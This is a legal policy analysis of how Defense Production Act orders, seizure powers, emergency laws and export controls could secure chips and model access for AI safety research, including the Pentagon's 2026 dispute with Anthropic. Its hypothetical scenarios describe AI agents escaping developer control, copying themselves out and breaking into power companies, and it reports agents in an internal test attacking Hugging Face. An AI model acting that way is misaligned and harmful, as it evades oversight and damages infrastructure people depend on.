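Once a company has accepted a rated order, it must fill that order even if doing so delays earlier unrated ones, as the Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocations Program* (2026) explains. Section 707 of the Act offers the company some protection if the customers whose orders were delayed sue. The eCFR's *Extension of priority ratings* also requires the company to place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill the original order. If Oracle accepted a rated order at Stargate Abilene,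 it would have to place one with the company that operates the building, and that company would have to place one with a supplier of cooling equipment.

A company that receives a rated order has to change its schedule only as far as necessary to meet the delivery date. A cloud provider with idle chips could use those first and then choose which customers to delay. If a particular training run caused the emergency, a rated order for computing time might not interrupt it.

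### When a company may refuse

A company must refuse a delivery date that it can't meet, but it has to offer the earliest date that it can. Commitments to unrated customers are no excuse for delay. It may refuse the whole order on several grounds, including these:

- The buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The company doesn't supply the item or perform the service.
- The company provides the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

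A cloud provider sells computing time every day, so it would have almost no ground for refusing a rated order. A company that kept all its chips for itself could refuse, but one that had sold some capacity would have to accept rated orders up to the amount, or the share of its production, that it had sold in the past two years. xAI may therefore have exposed itself to a rated order of about the size discussed here when it rented Anthropic Colossus 1, which held roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents when it opened. OpenAI could say that it sells access to models, not raw computing time. The government would then have to order the chips from Oracle or another company that rents them to OpenAI.

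The same rules apply to models. OpenAI or Anthropic would find it hard to refuse an order for access to a released model on the usual terms. They could more easily refuse an order for an unreleased model, because they have never sold it. The same is arguably true of a released model without its usual safeguards, a question that the Pentagon's 2026 threat against Anthropic also raised. This is a serious gap, because the model that causes an emergency and the models best able to study it may all be unreleased.

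Commerce can remove a developer's grounds for refusing a particular order, because those grounds come from the regulation rather than the Act and apply only "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". If it did so, the developer would have to argue from the Act itself, which requires the president to find only that the company is capable of the work.

A company that willfully disobeys an order commits a crime under section 103 of the Act, which carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a company with 100,000 chips, which would bring in $10,000 every three minutes at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The prison term would matter more to executives. The government could also ask a court to order the company to comply.

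### Set-asides, directives and allotments

If rated orders aren't enough, Commerce can use an allocation order. The eCFR's *Allocation Actions* describes three types: set-asides, directives and allotments. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from an action, and may divert a facility from one purpose to another. An allotment sets the maximum quantity of a resource that may go to a specific defense use.

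A set-aside suits a cloud provider, which can fill the later rated orders as part of its normal business. A directive suits a company that uses its own chips, because the company can move them from training to safety research without a sale. A single directive could also stop a specific dangerous training run and redirect its chips. An allotment would mainly be useful for dividing scarce chips among defense programs, such as safety research and cyber defense.

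The regulation lists no grounds for refusing an allocation order. A company that can't comply fully must say so immediately, give its reasons and comply as far as it can.

The government has to meet stricter conditions to issue an allocation order than a rated order. It can issue one only when rated orders can't meet defense needs, or when they would severely disrupt supplies to the rest of the economy for a prolonged period. It has to distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers and can't make any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. Commerce must also write a plan that describes the emergency, the resources it wants, the companies that will receive orders, the start and end dates, and the expected effect on civilian customers.

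To keep critical minerals in the country, Commerce issued a directive in August 2026 that, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), required companies to reserve all their sales of tungsten scrap and of "black mass", a product of battery recycling, for American buyers. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026) reports that the directive followed a presidential determination of July 30 and will run until August 27, 2027. Commerce issued it within five days of the determination, so the government can act quickly once it has prepared an allocation order. But the directive is a limited precedent for AI because it restricts who may buy a material and doesn't tell a company what to do with its own equipment.

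### A draft order

Suppose that agents running on an unreleased model have broken into several power companies. Homeland Security determines in writing that a program of containment and safety research promotes the national defense. Commerce completes its plan, chooses a cloud provider and issues a set-aside along these lines:

> From November 16, 2026 through February 13, 2027, the provider must reserve 100,000 H100 chips at its largest site for rated orders under the approved program. The reservation takes precedence over DO rated orders and unrated orders, but gives way to DX rated orders the provider has already accepted. The provider may rent out reserved chips that no rated order covers, if it can recover them within 24 hours.

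A Commerce official would sign the order, which would state that it was for national defense use. The government would then place rated orders each week. The first might buy 60,000 chips for seven days, or about 10 million chip-hours, to test released models for the same fault. It would carry a DX rating and give the provider six hours to answer. Another rated order would go to a developer for access to a released model to run the research agents. To study the escaped model itself, the government would probably have to issue a directive to that model's developer.

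The companies could challenge the order at several points.

| Part of the order | Likely objection | The government's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Approved program | Safety research isn't national defense | The research protects power companies, which are critical infrastructure |
| Set-aside | Rated orders alone would secure the chips | Long experiments need capacity that weekly orders can't hold |
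| Single provider | The burden isn't spread equitably | No other provider has enough connected chips, or else split the order |
| 100,000 chips | The program doesn't need so many | A list of planned experiments, with the size of each |
| No finding under 101(b) | The order controls the civilian market | It takes a tiny share of the market, but make the finding anyway |
| Idle reserved chips | The provider loses income without payment | Pay for the reservation as well as for the use |
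| Access to a model | The developer doesn't sell what the government wants | Order a released model, or use a directive for an unreleased one |

The objection to the set-aside may be the most dangerous one for the government. A judge reluctant to contradict the president about an emergency could still find that Commerce hadn't followed its own regulation. Rated orders can displace unrated customers, so Commerce would have to explain in its plan why rated orders wouldn't be enough. Its case would be weak if the experiments were short, but much stronger if each one occupied thousands of chips for weeks.

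The choice of a single provider is also weak, though easier to fix. Commerce could divide the order among four providers at 25,000 chips each if the research didn't need one large connected cluster. Most of the small experiments that automated researchers have handled well wouldn't need one.

Idle chips create a financial problem as well as a legal one. At $2 per chip-hour, the full reservation would be worth $4.8 million a day, or $432 million over 90 days. The draft reduces the loss by letting the provider rent out unused chips, but customers would pay less for chips they might lose at a day's notice. The government could avoid much of the dispute over idle chips by having its first experiments ready when the reservation begins.

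### The expiry date and H.R. 7688

Most DPA powers, including the power to issue this order, were due to lapse on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A stopgap law, H.R. 6500, reportedly extended them to December 11. Unless Congress extended them again, 64 of the 90 days in the draft order would fall after the powers had ended. A purchase contract signed before a lapse would probably be easier to enforce afterward than a set-aside, which depends on a continuing power to give orders.

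Four sections of the Act never lapse. Section 104 restricts wage and price controls, section 707 protects companies from liability for complying with the Act, section 708 allows voluntary agreements among competitors, and section 721 covers the review of foreign investment. None of them lets the government compel a company to supply chips. A 1975 law also preserves the president's power under section 101(c) to direct materials, equipment and services toward maximizing domestic energy supplies, but that power wouldn't cover AI research. Commerce's regulation also rests partly on the Selective Service Act, which has a separate priority power for military supplies. That power could support some rated orders for the armed forces after a lapse, but not set-asides.

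The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688) would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by August 13 nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

The Congressional Research Service describes the bill as limiting Title I to declared national emergencies, declared natural disasters and public health emergencies. But the bill's text adds the emergency condition only to section 101(b), so it would restrict only control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. It would also limit that control to one year, with a possible 180-day extension. On this reading, an order for 100,000 chips from one provider still wouldn't need a declared emergency. Even under the broader reading, the president could declare a national emergency, which would be easy to justify after AI agents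 had broken into power companies.

The bill also removes "or appropriate" from section 101(a), a smaller change that could cause more trouble for safety research. The president would have to consider an order necessary for the national defense, not just appropriate. A company could then question why safety research needed 100,000 chips, when the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left more than half of their model credit unspent.

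Other changes in the bill would favor the government. It raises the maximum fine under section 103 to $100,000. It also lets agencies waive or revise regulations to speed up purchases under Title I of critical technologies, as defined in the law on foreign investment. If AI chips or models met that definition, Commerce could try to waive its duty to spread an allocation order among suppliers, or its rule that rated orders must be tried before allocation. Waiving both would remove the two strongest procedural objections to the draft order.

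## The Pentagon's 2026 threat to compel Anthropic

The government came close to using Title I on an AI company in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic. He wanted fewer restrictions on its Claude models, but a demand for safety research would raise the same question of whether the government can compel a developer to supply something it doesn't already sell.

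### From a contract dispute to a ban

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users looser terms than commercial customers but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

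In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions for a new deployment. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In a memorandum on January 9, 2026, Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and the Pentagon's partners. Alternatively, he might use the DPA to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. That day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman threatened only to end the partnership and designate the company a risk, and the Associated Press reported that officials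 seemed to be backing away from the DPA.

About an hour before the deadline, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He formalized the designation on March 3 under two procurement laws.

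The government almost certainly never issued a DPA order. None appears among the actions that Anthropic challenged in court, and the California judge's account of the dispute mentions the DPA only as a threat by Hegseth. But the judge's first injunction, in March, let the government take any lawful action that it could have taken on February 27, so it didn't rule out a later DPA order.

### Two courts disagree

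Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. It won most of its claims in California on August 27. The judge found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which requires an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system.

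The DPA threat hurt the government's case. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that using the DPA would have meant Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with calling it a danger days later. The judge also faulted the Pentagon's procedure. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract, wrote the assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

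An emergency compute order could fail in the same way. If the president announced that a company must give up 100,000 chips and Commerce wrote its allocation plan afterward, a judge could treat the plan as an excuse for a decision already made. The speed of an AI emergency would make this mistake more likely, which is another reason to prepare the plan in advance.

In the Washington case, however, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The case concerned the second law Hegseth invoked, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The majority held that training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the government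 could now designate any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike.

The same court had already refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges were reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during an active military conflict. A court might be similarly reluctant if a company asked it to quickly halt a compute order during an AI emergency.

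On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work, but the ruling doesn't extend the ban to the rest of the government.

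If the September ruling survives, a government could threaten to exclude a developer that refuses to cooperate on safety. But carrying out the threat would produce no research, and the government would lose access to a model it might need.

### Existing products and new ones

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published the day after Hegseth made the threat, is the most useful legal analysis of it. Rozenshtein is a law professor who later filed briefs supporting Anthropic, but he takes the government's arguments seriously. He argues that the government's position gets weaker as its demand moves further from what the company already sells.

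The government has a strong legal case if it only wants priority access to the same Claude that other customers get. Agencies regularly use the priority power this way, including for software and IT services.

Demanding the same model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions is harder to defend. The government could argue that it is asking for the same product, with the same weights and capabilities, on different terms. Its best textual argument is that section 101 lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, which could include lifting Anthropic's restrictions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions are part of the service, and that it offers nobody an unrestricted Claude. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks neither argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favors the government.

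Some facts from the California case help the government here. If the limits on military use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic was willing to negotiate most of them away, they look more like terms of sale than part of the product. But the government won in Washington by arguing that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude through training. Relying on that argument makes it harder for the government to claim that an unrestricted Claude is the same product.

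Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safety training would be harder still to justify, because the result looks like a new product. The California judge found that Anthropic can't update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which supports this view. The government's best answer is that retraining amounts to developing a critical technology item, which the DPA counts as a service.

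The law doesn't clearly say whether the government can make companies accept contracts for products they don't ordinarily supply. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security believe they have this power, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces. Baker disagrees, because Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political weight, supports his reading. He also finds that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, so its broadest textual argument has had little testing.

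Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in the courts' powers. The DPA expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position, but a court might still hesitate to make a company build something at odds with its own product. Retraining would also raise the unsettled question of whether the First Amendment protects a developer's training choices as speech.

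If the government had issued the order, Bullock expected Anthropic to comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and to immediately ask for a temporary restraining order, which a court can grant within days. If such an order paused a 90-day safety program for two weeks, the program would lose about 34 million of its 216 million chip-hours, unless the government extended the reservation.

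The government may never need to go to court. Baker observes that simply having a power can be enough to get a result through consultation. This didn't work with Anthropic, but Anthropic objected strongly to the two uses at stake. A developer whose own model had escaped would have much less reason to resist a request for help.

### Applying the distinction to safety work

Ordering a cloud provider to supply computing time is like the first of Rozenshtein's cases, because the provider already rents out its chips. If the government instead ordered a company to run a research program it doesn't sell, that would be closer to forced retraining.

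| Order | Nearest demand on Anthropic | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud provider rents out 100,000 chips | Priority access to Claude | Strong |
| A developer provides a released model on its usual terms | Priority access to Claude | Strong |
| A developer waives terms that forbid hacking tests | Claude without contractual restrictions | Uncertain |
| A developer runs a safety research program for the government | Forced retraining | Weak |
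| A developer retrains a dangerous model with a new safety method | Forced retraining | Weak |

The draft order described earlier relies mostly on the first two rows. If the government's own researchers or a willing contractor ran the program, no company would have to supply something new. But most of the people who know the models best work for the developers.

The third row matters because safety researchers may need a model to attempt attacks that its developer normally blocks. The government's power to demand such a model could depend on what the developer already supplies. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted for a limited group of users. If the government ordered Mythos 5, it could argue that it was ordering an existing product.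 Its case would be weaker against a developer that had never supplied such a version to anyone.

AP quotes Joel Dodge, an attorney at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, as saying that the government has never used the DPA to make a company produce something it considers unsafe. Unlike the Pentagon's demand, a safety order like the one in the last row would usually ask for something the company considers safer, which should make a judge more sympathetic. The statutory question would remain, because a retrained model is a new product whether the training adds safeguards or removes them. The developer might also believe, perhaps correctly, that the government's chosen method would make the model worse.

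A directive to move a company's own chips from capability training to safety research doesn't fit neatly into any of these rows. The government would be allocating a facility rather than ordering a product, and the argument from "upon such conditions" is strongest when the condition concerns how someone uses a facility. The government would have a good case for taking the chips away from a training run, but a weaker one for telling the company's staff which experiments to design, since that is again a research service the company doesn't sell.

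### A milder precedent in Executive Order 14110

President Biden had already applied the DPA to AI in Executive Order 14110 of 2023. He used Title VII, which lets the government gather information, to require AI companies to report on their training activities, model weights and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave. Trump revoked the order at the start of his second term.

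Rozenshtein notes that this precedent makes it harder for a company to claim that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all. But it gives little support to a compute order, because losing 100,000 chips would stop a company's work in a way that filing a report doesn't. Republicans had criticized even the reporting requirement as "overreach". By that standard, an order to redirect chips would be far worse, though the Trump administration's threat to Anthropic suggests the objection may not stop a Republican president.

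The government could still use the two powers together. To write a good compute order, officials need to know which models are in training and what tests have shown. Regular reports would give them some of this information before an emergency, while there is still time to study it.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, the government restricted frontier models through export controls rather than the DPA. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer, which went further than the order required. The company said it had to do so to ensure compliance, according to a statement quoted in Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

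As Anthropic understood it, the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against some hacking tasks. Anthropic considered the problem narrow. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce lifted the controls about 18 days later and that access began returning on July 1. National Law Review calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

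An export control can give a developer a strong reason to cooperate with the government, though it can't compel research. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had worked closely with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale, so Commerce could get help with a review without a rated order. This pressure would be weaker for a model the developer didn't plan to release.

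The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. If Commerce used the same wording after a model escaped, some of the developer's researchers would lose access to the model they needed to study. A government that wanted both containment and safety research would have to exempt those researchers, or license them individually, before the order took effect.

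## Other powers to seize property or block activity

Commerce's directive to Anthropic relied on a law outside the DPA, and the government has several others it could use to take over property or block what a company does with it. These laws would matter most if Title I lapsed, or if a company defied an order and officials wanted to run the machines themselves. Most of the powers to take property require a war or a company's refusal to fill a military order. The blocking powers are easier to use, but they can only free up chips, not assign them to safety research.

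### Requisition under the original DPA

The DPA once let the president requisition materials, property and facilities for national defense under Title II of the 1950 Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*. That power would have suited a compute order well, because the government could have taken a data center, paid the owner and chosen the research itself. Levin (2025) testified to Congress that many of the Act's provisions came from the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942.

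The power to requisition property under Title II lapsed on June 30, 1953, under amendments Congress passed that year, according to Nicastro (2024). Only a new law could restore it. An allocation order can still control how an owner uses a facility, but it can't put officials in charge of the facility.

The lapse also gives companies an argument against broad allocation orders. Congress listed requisition separately from allocation and then let the requisition power expire, so a company could argue that allocation must mean something less than taking. That argument would be fairly weak against an order for 100,000 chips for 90 days, but much stronger against one that reserved all of a company's chips indefinitely.

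### Seizing a plant after a refusal

Two other seizure powers are still in force. Both allow the government to take over a plant only if the owner refuses or fails to fill a government order.

The Military Selective Service Act, the law behind the military draft, lets the president seize a company's facilities without a war or a declared emergency. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the president must find that national security requires prompt delivery of certain articles or materials, and Congress must have authorized their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission. If a company that receives an order for them won't give it precedence, fill it on time or supply the right quality, the president may take immediate possession of its "plant, mine, or other facility" and have an agency run it. The government then pays rent. Willful refusal is also a felony, punishable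 by up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both, according to the fuller text on FindLaw, a legal reference site.

This power fits a chip factory much better than a data center. It covers articles and materials, but not services such as computing time. The government might argue that a retrained model is an article, but it would struggle to argue that a week of experiments is one. After a seizure, the government could run the plant only to produce the articles it needed.

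The requirement of exclusive military use would also rule out research to protect power companies or hospitals, even if the armed forces benefited from it too. The reference to the Atomic Energy Commission might help a little. The commission no longer exists, but the Energy Department now oversees its weapons laboratories, including Los Alamos. An Energy Department program might have a better claim than one run by Homeland Security, if Congress had authorized the purchases.

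The government also can't place an order worth more than $25 million until it has notified the armed services committees and waited through 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may pass a resolution of disapproval. This rule would apply to the 90-day order for 100,000 chips, which would cost about $432 million. If the government had sent notice on November 16, 2026, when the draft set-aside began, the 60 days would probably have restarted when the new Congress met in January. The order then could not have begun until March, after the 90 days were over.

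Officials could try to avoid the wait by splitting the order. Five days of 100,000 chips would cost $24 million, so 18 consecutive orders would cover the whole period without any exceeding the limit. But a court might well treat the 18 orders as one.

The other seizure power, in Title 10 of the U.S. Code, applies only in time of war or when war is imminent. It has no spending limit or waiting period. The president, through any department, may order necessary products or materials that a company usually makes or can make. If the company refuses to fill the order, or to sell at a price the department head considers reasonable, the government may take over a plant that can make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that the department head thinks could readily be converted to make them.

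In a war, the government could probably use Title 10 to seize a data center that supplies military AI. Title 10 gives the government more freedom after a seizure than the Selective Service Act does, because officials may use the plant to manufacture any product needed in wartime. A more reliable model for the armed forces might count as such a product, but a judge would have to accept that training a model is a kind of manufacturing.

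Neither power fits a case in which a company has lost control of its own model in peacetime. Using the Selective Service Act would require a military purchase that Congress had already authorized, and using the Title 10 power would require an enemy.

### Communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or put them under a government department. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the president as having these sweeping powers in wartime or a national emergency. The text in the U.S. Code is narrower, because different facilities have different triggers:

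- For radio stations, the president may act in a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or any "other national emergency".
- For wire facilities, which include the cables that connect data centers, there must be a war or a threat of war. The power ends no later than six months after the war or threat does, and Congress can end it sooner.
- The president can give some messages priority over others only during a war in which the United States is engaged.

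A court would probably expect Congress to add data centers to the section expressly, as it did telephone and telegraph lines in 1942. The takeover power covered radio but not wire until Congress passed a separate law that year to extend it. The report on that bill in the Congressional Serial Set notes that President Wilson's authority over both systems in the First World War was no longer in force. A president might still call a data center a facility for wire communication because it sends and receives a great deal over wires, but its main job is computing.

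Section 706 would be more useful for containment. During a war or a threat of war, the president could close the network links to a data center where a dangerous model was running, which would stop the model from copying itself to outside systems or attacking them. During a war, he could also give priority to the links between reserved chips and researchers in other cities, which Commerce's rated orders might not cover. He couldn't use the section to tell anyone what to compute.

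### Eminent domain and state governors

Under eminent domain, the government can take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. It does not need a war or emergency, but Congress must have authorized the acquisition and provided the money. The general federal condemnation statute covers real estate. Under a companion law, the government gets title as soon as it files a declaration of taking and deposits its estimate of the price, and the owner can contest the amount later. The government can also take temporary use of a building, as it did with warehouses in the Second World War.

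The most valuable things in a data center are not real estate. Servers slide out of their racks, so a court would probably treat them as movable property. If the government took a 90-day lease on a building at Stargate Abilene, Oracle might ask for its chips back. The lease would not include the model weights either. If Congress passed a law that also covered the chips, the government could use them for any research it chose, but a Congress willing to act that quickly could write a law better suited to directing compute toward safety work.

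State governors have broader powers to seize property than most federal officials. Under the Texas Disaster Act, which would apply to the Abilene campus, the governor may commandeer or use any private property if necessary to cope with a disaster, and the owner can claim compensation. The Act's definition of a disaster covers man-made causes and cybersecurity events. If escaped agents were shutting down Texas hospitals, the governor could plausibly take chips for research on stopping the agents. A disaster declaration lasts 30 days unless the governor renews it, so a 90-day program would need two renewals.

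California's Emergency Services Act is even broader on paper, because it lets the governor commandeer private personnel as well as property. Many of the leading AI researchers work in California, and the DPA does not allow the government to draft them. But relying on the California power would be very risky. A court would closely scrutinize any attempt to conscript software engineers, and unwilling researchers are unlikely to do good work.

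A governor's powers also end at the state border. Texas could take chips in Abilene but couldn't order a California developer to supply a model to run on them. It would have to pay $432 million from its own budget or persuade Washington to pay. If Commerce had already placed a rated order for the same chips, the federal order would take precedence. These powers would help most if a governor acted at the federal government's request in the first few days, while federal officials prepared their own order.

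### Declared emergencies and IEEPA

Presidents normally declare national emergencies under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declaration activates only powers that Congress has placed in other laws, and the president must specify which ones he is using. An emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it. The emergency that President Trump declared at the southern border in February 2019 was continued twice before President Biden ended it in January 2021, according to the notes to the Act on GovInfo.

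The most important of those other laws is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the basis for most American economic sanctions. It lets the president block or regulate property and transactions only if they involve some foreign interest and the country faces an unusual and extraordinary threat whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. He can confiscate property only after an attack or during hostilities, and only from the foreign parties responsible.

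A recent example is *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, an executive order President Trump signed on August 26, 2026. It is numbered 14420 on the White House website and 14421 in the Federal Register. Trump found that foreign-supplied equipment for the power grid was a threat from abroad, partly because it might contain digital backdoors. He added that the growth of AI and data centers had made the country more dependent on reliable electricity.

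The order prohibits new purchases and installations of foreign-made grid equipment if three things are true:

- A foreign country or national has an interest in the property, which can be as little as an interest in the supply contract.
- The equipment, or a critical component or service for it, comes from a company tied to a covered foreign government, such as one under a US arms embargo.
- The energy secretary determines that the deal creates an undue risk of sabotage or supply disruption, or some other unacceptable risk to national security.

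The energy secretary may also set conditions on equipment already running and require its owner to isolate, disconnect or replace it. Before doing so, he has to consider whether the power will stay on and whether secure replacements are available. Trump had declared a similar emergency in 2020. Foley & Lardner's *Grid Security Redux* finds that the two orders differ mainly in which foreign actors they cover.

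A president could write a similar order for AI if the threat came from abroad. Suppose a foreign intelligence service stole a powerful model and was running it on rented American chips. IEEPA would let the government block the rental and freeze the customer's payments. It might also let officials require the data center to isolate the affected machines, as the energy secretary can with grid equipment. The government could then use a rated order to buy the freed chips for safety research.

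IEEPA fits badly when an American company loses control of its own model, because the threat originates in the United States. The government could argue that the model had copied itself to servers abroad, or that foreign states were trying to steal it. That might establish a foreign threat, but the government's action would have to address that threat. Moving the company's chips from a training run to its safety team does little to prevent foreign theft.

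A foreign property interest would be easier to find, though not guaranteed. The Taiwanese factories that make most leading AI chips keep no interest in a chip once the buyer has paid for it. The government would have a better case if a foreign lender had a claim on the chips or a foreign customer had a contract to use them. The same order might therefore cover one data center but not an otherwise identical one whose lenders and customers are all American.

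Even if both conditions held, ordering research would require a broad reading of IEEPA. The government's best argument is that the law lets the president "direct and compel" the use of foreign-linked property, as well as prohibit it, so he could order that the chips be used for safety work. But presidents have used the law overwhelmingly to stop transactions, and the Supreme Court's ruling that it doesn't authorize tariffs makes a broad reading less likely to succeed.

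IEEPA also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, which prevents the president from using it to control "informational materials" such as films and publications. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a model and its answers may qualify too. If so, IEEPA would be a poor tool for cutting off foreign users from a dangerous chatbot. The exemption wouldn't protect chip sales, but it would generally protect published safety research, so the government couldn't rely on IEEPA to keep the results of an emergency program from researchers abroad.

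### Export controls

Export controls require no declared emergency. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a company to get a license before it sends controlled goods or technology abroad, or before it releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Commerce can impose this requirement on a single company immediately through a private notice known as an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, it has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

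The directive to Anthropic showed how quickly such powers can take effect. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that Anthropic, which couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, withdrew both models within hours. By comparison, even an emergency rated order gives a company six hours just to reply.

The legal basis was much weaker than the result suggests. The Harvard Law Review essay explains that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted every foreign national. Commerce also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The larger problem is that using a model may not count as an export at all. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and Commerce's earlier guidance said potential access to technology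 isn't a release. Someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the weights.

Commerce's best reply is that users can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But engineers can also reconstruct something like an ordinary program's source code from the finished version, and the regulations expressly exclude the finished version from the deemed-export rule. Rozenshtein also suggests that dangerous answers could themselves be controlled technology if they contain information necessary to build a cyberweapon. That theory would justify blocking some answers more easily than blocking the whole model.

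Model weights are the clearest case for export control because the weights are the technology. But users of a hosted model never receive them, so controlling the weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. The government briefly controlled model weights under President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. It formally removed them from the control list in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so Commerce would probably need another company-specific letter to control them in an emergency.

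These gaps matter a great deal for loss of control because the most dangerous model may be one that a developer has never released and runs only internally. If American staff operate it on American chips, running it involves no export. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were in an internal OpenAI test, so an export control on public access would not have stopped them.

The rule that removed the weights also moved export controls closer to regulating how people use chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI, announced the rule on November 15, and it took effect four days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), advanced chips now require a license if they are bound for any data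 center that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company based in China, Macau or certain other countries. That threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each.

The control continues to apply after the chips arrive. If a foreign data center starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company years later, it must get authorization. Commerce could use this to bargain, for example by offering a license to a data center in Malaysia on condition that the owner keep some chips free for American safety research. The owner could decline and give up the Chinese customer, so this would be a trade rather than an order. The control also wouldn't affect chips that had never left the United States.

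WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about Commerce's authority to issue the new rule. Commerce had previously advised companies that providing computing capacity wasn't subject to export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers to remote access. A company challenging the rule could reasonably ask why Commerce supported the bill if it already had the power.

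### Presidential memoranda and draft orders

Presidents also direct federal agencies through executive orders and national-security memoranda, some of them classified. These bind a private company only if a statute gives the president power over it. The Supreme Court's 1952 decision against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills is the best-known authority for that limit.

The grid order of August 26, 2026, binds companies because it rests on IEEPA. On September 29, Trump signed another order telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that this order imposes no obligations on private parties and has no penalties. The review of frontier models that the president set up in June is also voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

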